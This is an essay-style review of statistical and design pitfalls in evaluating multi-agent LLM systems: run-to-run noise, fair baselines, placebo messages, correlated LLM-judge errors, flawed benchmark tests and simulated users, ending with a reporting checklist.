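A fair coin would produce a split as uneven as 27 to 9 only about 0.4% of the time. The researchers made three comparisons, so they multiplied this by three (a Bonferroni correction) and got 1.2%, which would count as significant in most studies. If they had stopped after one run, they could have reported an 18-point advantage for a mechanism that hadn't yet done anything.

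The second run reversed the result. Together, the two runs give 45 wins, 30 losses and 125 ties. The gap of (45 − 30) / 200 = 7.5 points is no longer significant (p = 0.32 after correction).

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy consider only the comparison between no coordination and intercept completely clean. The pull setup runs extra code on every turn, although that code returns the prompt unchanged when there are no warnings. The clean comparison shows a pooled gap of 5 points (95% confidence interval −2 to +12).

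Gaps like these are mostly what chance would produce. If two equivalent setups get different outcomes on a share *d* of *n* tasks, the standard deviation of the gap is about √(*d*/*n*). In the clean comparison, the outcomes differed on 58 of 200 tasks, so *d* = 0.29. With 100 tasks, the standard deviation is 5.4 points and about 95% of gaps should fall within 11 points of zero, so a gap of 10 is unremarkable. A gap of 18 is unusual and might reflect a small difference between the setups that the researchers didn't find, but it didn't reappear, which makes luck more likely.

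Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found comparable variation in single agents. They ran each of twelve configurations ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model choose the same words every time, didn't remove the variation. A typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. It would be √5 times as large with 100 tasks instead of 500, and the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times that of one run. Multiplying these gives about 4.7 points, close to the 5.4 calculated above.

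### Counting only the attempts where coordination could help

Pass^k is the probability that *k* attempts at a task all succeed. It is stricter than pass@k, the probability that at least one of them does. For one of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy propose a version called coordination-active pass^k, which counts only cases where the coordination mechanism could have an effect. In their study, these were second attempts at tasks where the first had failed.

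In the first run, the comparison between setups depends on which attempts are counted. All three setups succeeded on exactly 54% of second attempts. Over both attempts, pull succeeded 58% of the time and intercept 49%, but the whole difference came from first attempts, when there were no warnings to read.

Each comparison covers tasks that both setups had failed at first. When pull was compared with intercept, each recovered on 28% of tasks. Pull recovered on 14% when compared with no coordination, which recovered on 29%. Intercept recovered on 20% in its comparison with no coordination, which recovered on 34%. The warnings may have done some harm, perhaps because the last three calls in a failed attempt often did not cause the failure. However, each comparison covers only 28 to 35 tasks, and most were ties, so the results are also compatible with no effect or even a modest benefit.

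Agents completed around a third of the failed tasks on a second try without any warnings. A study that reported only how often agents recovered after receiving help would therefore overstate the effect of that help, because many of them would have recovered anyway.

Restricting the data this way makes a large sample more important. The researchers estimate that an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gain requires 249 paired tasks, and the same chance of detecting a 5-point gain requires 1,003. Only about 30% of retail tasks were coordination-active. If outcomes on those tasks vary as much as on the rest, detecting a 10-point gain would take roughly 800 retail tasks in total, but the public set has 114.

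### Are most published gains noise?

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy list ten published gains and report that seven are below their "noise floor" of 12 points, the upper end of the clean comparison's confidence interval. One more is between 12 and 15 points, and two are above 15. The seven include a 1.8-point gain from using a group of agents on short coding problems and a 6-point difference between two communication methods in SILO-BENCH. The ten gains come from eight papers, one of which, Reflexion, is about a single-agent method.

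This doesn't show that the seven gains are due to chance. Chance produces smaller gaps as the sample grows. With the same variation, 95% of chance gaps across 1,000 paired tasks would fall within about 3 points of zero, so a 6-point gain could be convincing. One of the ten also measures the similarity of texts rather than success. The researchers rightly present the list as a reason to repeat experiments, not as a judgment of the papers.

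Their own evidence is also narrow, coming mainly from one model, one kind of task and two runs. In smaller tests, Haiku had gaps of zero on airline tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had gaps of 3 to 20 points on retail tasks. They conclude that each model and domain needs its own floor, which is sensible, but the small tests hardly establish it. With only 30 tasks and the same variation as in the main experiment, chance alone could produce gaps of up to about 19 points. They also chose to save three calls after a pilot study, and applied the coordination-active measure to data they had already collected.

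### More computation, or better coordination?

Repeating an experiment doesn't correct an unfair baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies, five of which compared teams with both a single quick answer and several independent answers combined, usually by vote. Teams beat the single answer in 123 of 318 such comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 they had no advantage over the combined answers. Most of those 53 gains over the single answer were small enough to be noise.

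These figures don't show how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and several tested debates on question sets. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes results that favour teams, including a proof that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as tasks get deeper, and a system that completed a million-step task without error by splitting it into single steps. The results for and against teams rest on different assumptions about information, context, communication and computation.

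Even a comparison at equal computation can suggest that communication helped agents a lot without proving that the content of their messages did. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, on a hidden-profile task with four options. Five agents with different evidence chose correctly 18.2% of the time after a debate, while a vote over 30 independent answers, which used nearly as many tokens, was right 1% of the time.

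In one debate experiment, replacing the agents' messages with messages from unrelated questions raised accuracy to 24.8%, about the same as guessing. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. In the real debate, agents rarely abandoned the wrong option once all their peers had named it, and the irrelevant messages broke that agreement. The debate with irrelevant messages used 48% more tokens, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows why a study needs to test whether the content of the messages matters.

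### Judges that make the same mistakes

Cemri and colleagues checked their LLM judge against human experts using Cohen's kappa, but agreement on a small sample may not reveal mistakes the judge shares with the agents. For example, a judge might use the same wrong default value as the agent and miss the error.

Adding judges may not solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

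effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. For three judges with ρ = 0.56, this gives about 1.4. Their majority vote was 93.3% accurate, barely better than one judge. Using different companies' models didn't make the errors more independent. On the same examples, the errors of three Gemini models had a lower average correlation, 0.42.

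Judges can also favour some systems over others. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), they overrate models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. They underrate stronger models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that judges accept too many wrong answers, but finds that most still rank strong and weak models correctly.

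None of these three studies tested judges on traces of teams at work, but they suggest some caution about failure labels, such as those GPT-5 assigned in CooperBench, where some of the agents also ran GPT-5. The pass rates in CooperBench don't have this problem because they come from running tests. A judge that is 90% accurate overall could still be harsher on teams than on single agents, so people need to label some runs from each system separately to check whether the judge is biased in a comparison.

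### Tests that reject correct work

Scores based on running tests can also be misleading. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 GitHub issues that both Kim and colleagues and Bjarnason and colleagues used. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark and a report in The Decoder, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems) had tests that reject correct solutions. At least 16% of the full benchmark therefore has this flaw. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

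These two faults affect comparisons differently. If no agent can pass 16% of the tasks, a real difference of 10 points between a team and a single agent will look like about 8. Exposure in training is harder to correct for. An agent that has memorized a fix may not need help, which would make teams look less useful than they are on new problems. Kim and colleagues rightly held prompts and tools constant across architectures, which many earlier studies hadn't done, but that can't correct either fault.

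Simulated customers can also make a task impossible. Reviewers for τ²-bench read 50 retail conversations and found that the customer, played by GPT-4.1, had made a mistake in 20 of them. In six of those, the mistake prevented the agent from completing the task. If this happens to only one of the two setups in a paired comparison, the faulty conversation counts as a win or loss. Some of the noise that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy measured may have come from their simulated customer, although it used a different model.

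### Teams made of one model

CooperBench's pairs, ALEM's main teams and Anthropic's swarms each consisted of copies of one model, so their results are a poor guide to how agents from different companies will interact. Copies tend to make the same choices, but they may understand each other more easily.

A team of different models isn't necessarily a better test than a team of copies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, which made the agents' errors less alike but raised the accuracy of their vote by only 0.3 points. A mixed team can also do badly because one model is weak, not because the models work poorly together. To tell which is the cause, researchers need each model's score alone and with copies of itself, as well as the mixed team's score.

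Developers' own publications do little to fill this gap. Anderson points out that the only multi-agent evaluations in them are Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests in the system card for Claude Opus 5. He also argues that testing one agent can't show how a larger group will develop.

### Would people do better?

Few studies have checked whether human teams would avoid these failures, and the results so far depend on the task. Pairs of programmers did much better than pairs of agents under CooperBench's restrictions. In HiddenBench, human groups did better than GPT-4.1 groups but still got most answers wrong. In ALEM, three people outscored every team of agents on the hardest setting, but the players were Tessera and colleagues, who created the game. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) also compares human and LLM groups directly.

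Human teams may outscore agent teams simply because people are more skilled at the tasks, so a higher score doesn't show that they coordinate better. It would be more informative to compare coordination gaps, meaning how far each group's score drops when its members work together instead of alone. For example, if people complete 95% of tasks alone and 90% in pairs, their gap is 5 points. If agents complete 55% alone and 30% in pairs, their gap is 25 points.

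Tests with simulated customers can overstate how well agents perform with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 451 real participants across 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave more information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. The benchmark's pass-or-fail score also had little relation to how people rated the service.

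Agents have less to agree on when a user is vague or impatient. A team that divides a clearly written task well might do much worse if each member had to guess what the user meant.

### What a study should report

- The team's success rate, the solo baseline, and the result of combining independent attempts, with the tokens, calls, cost and time that each used.
- The number of tasks and repeated runs, with wins, losses and ties for each paired comparison.
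- Results for the runs in which the coordination mechanism could act, alongside the results for all runs.
- A placebo condition, such as irrelevant messages of similar length, if the study claims that communication helped.
- The exact model behind every agent, simulated user and judge, and whether teams of different models gave the same result.
- Human checks of the judge's labels, separately for each system, and of the tests for a sample of failed tasks.
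- Human solo and team scores under the same restrictions, if the study claims that people coordinate better.
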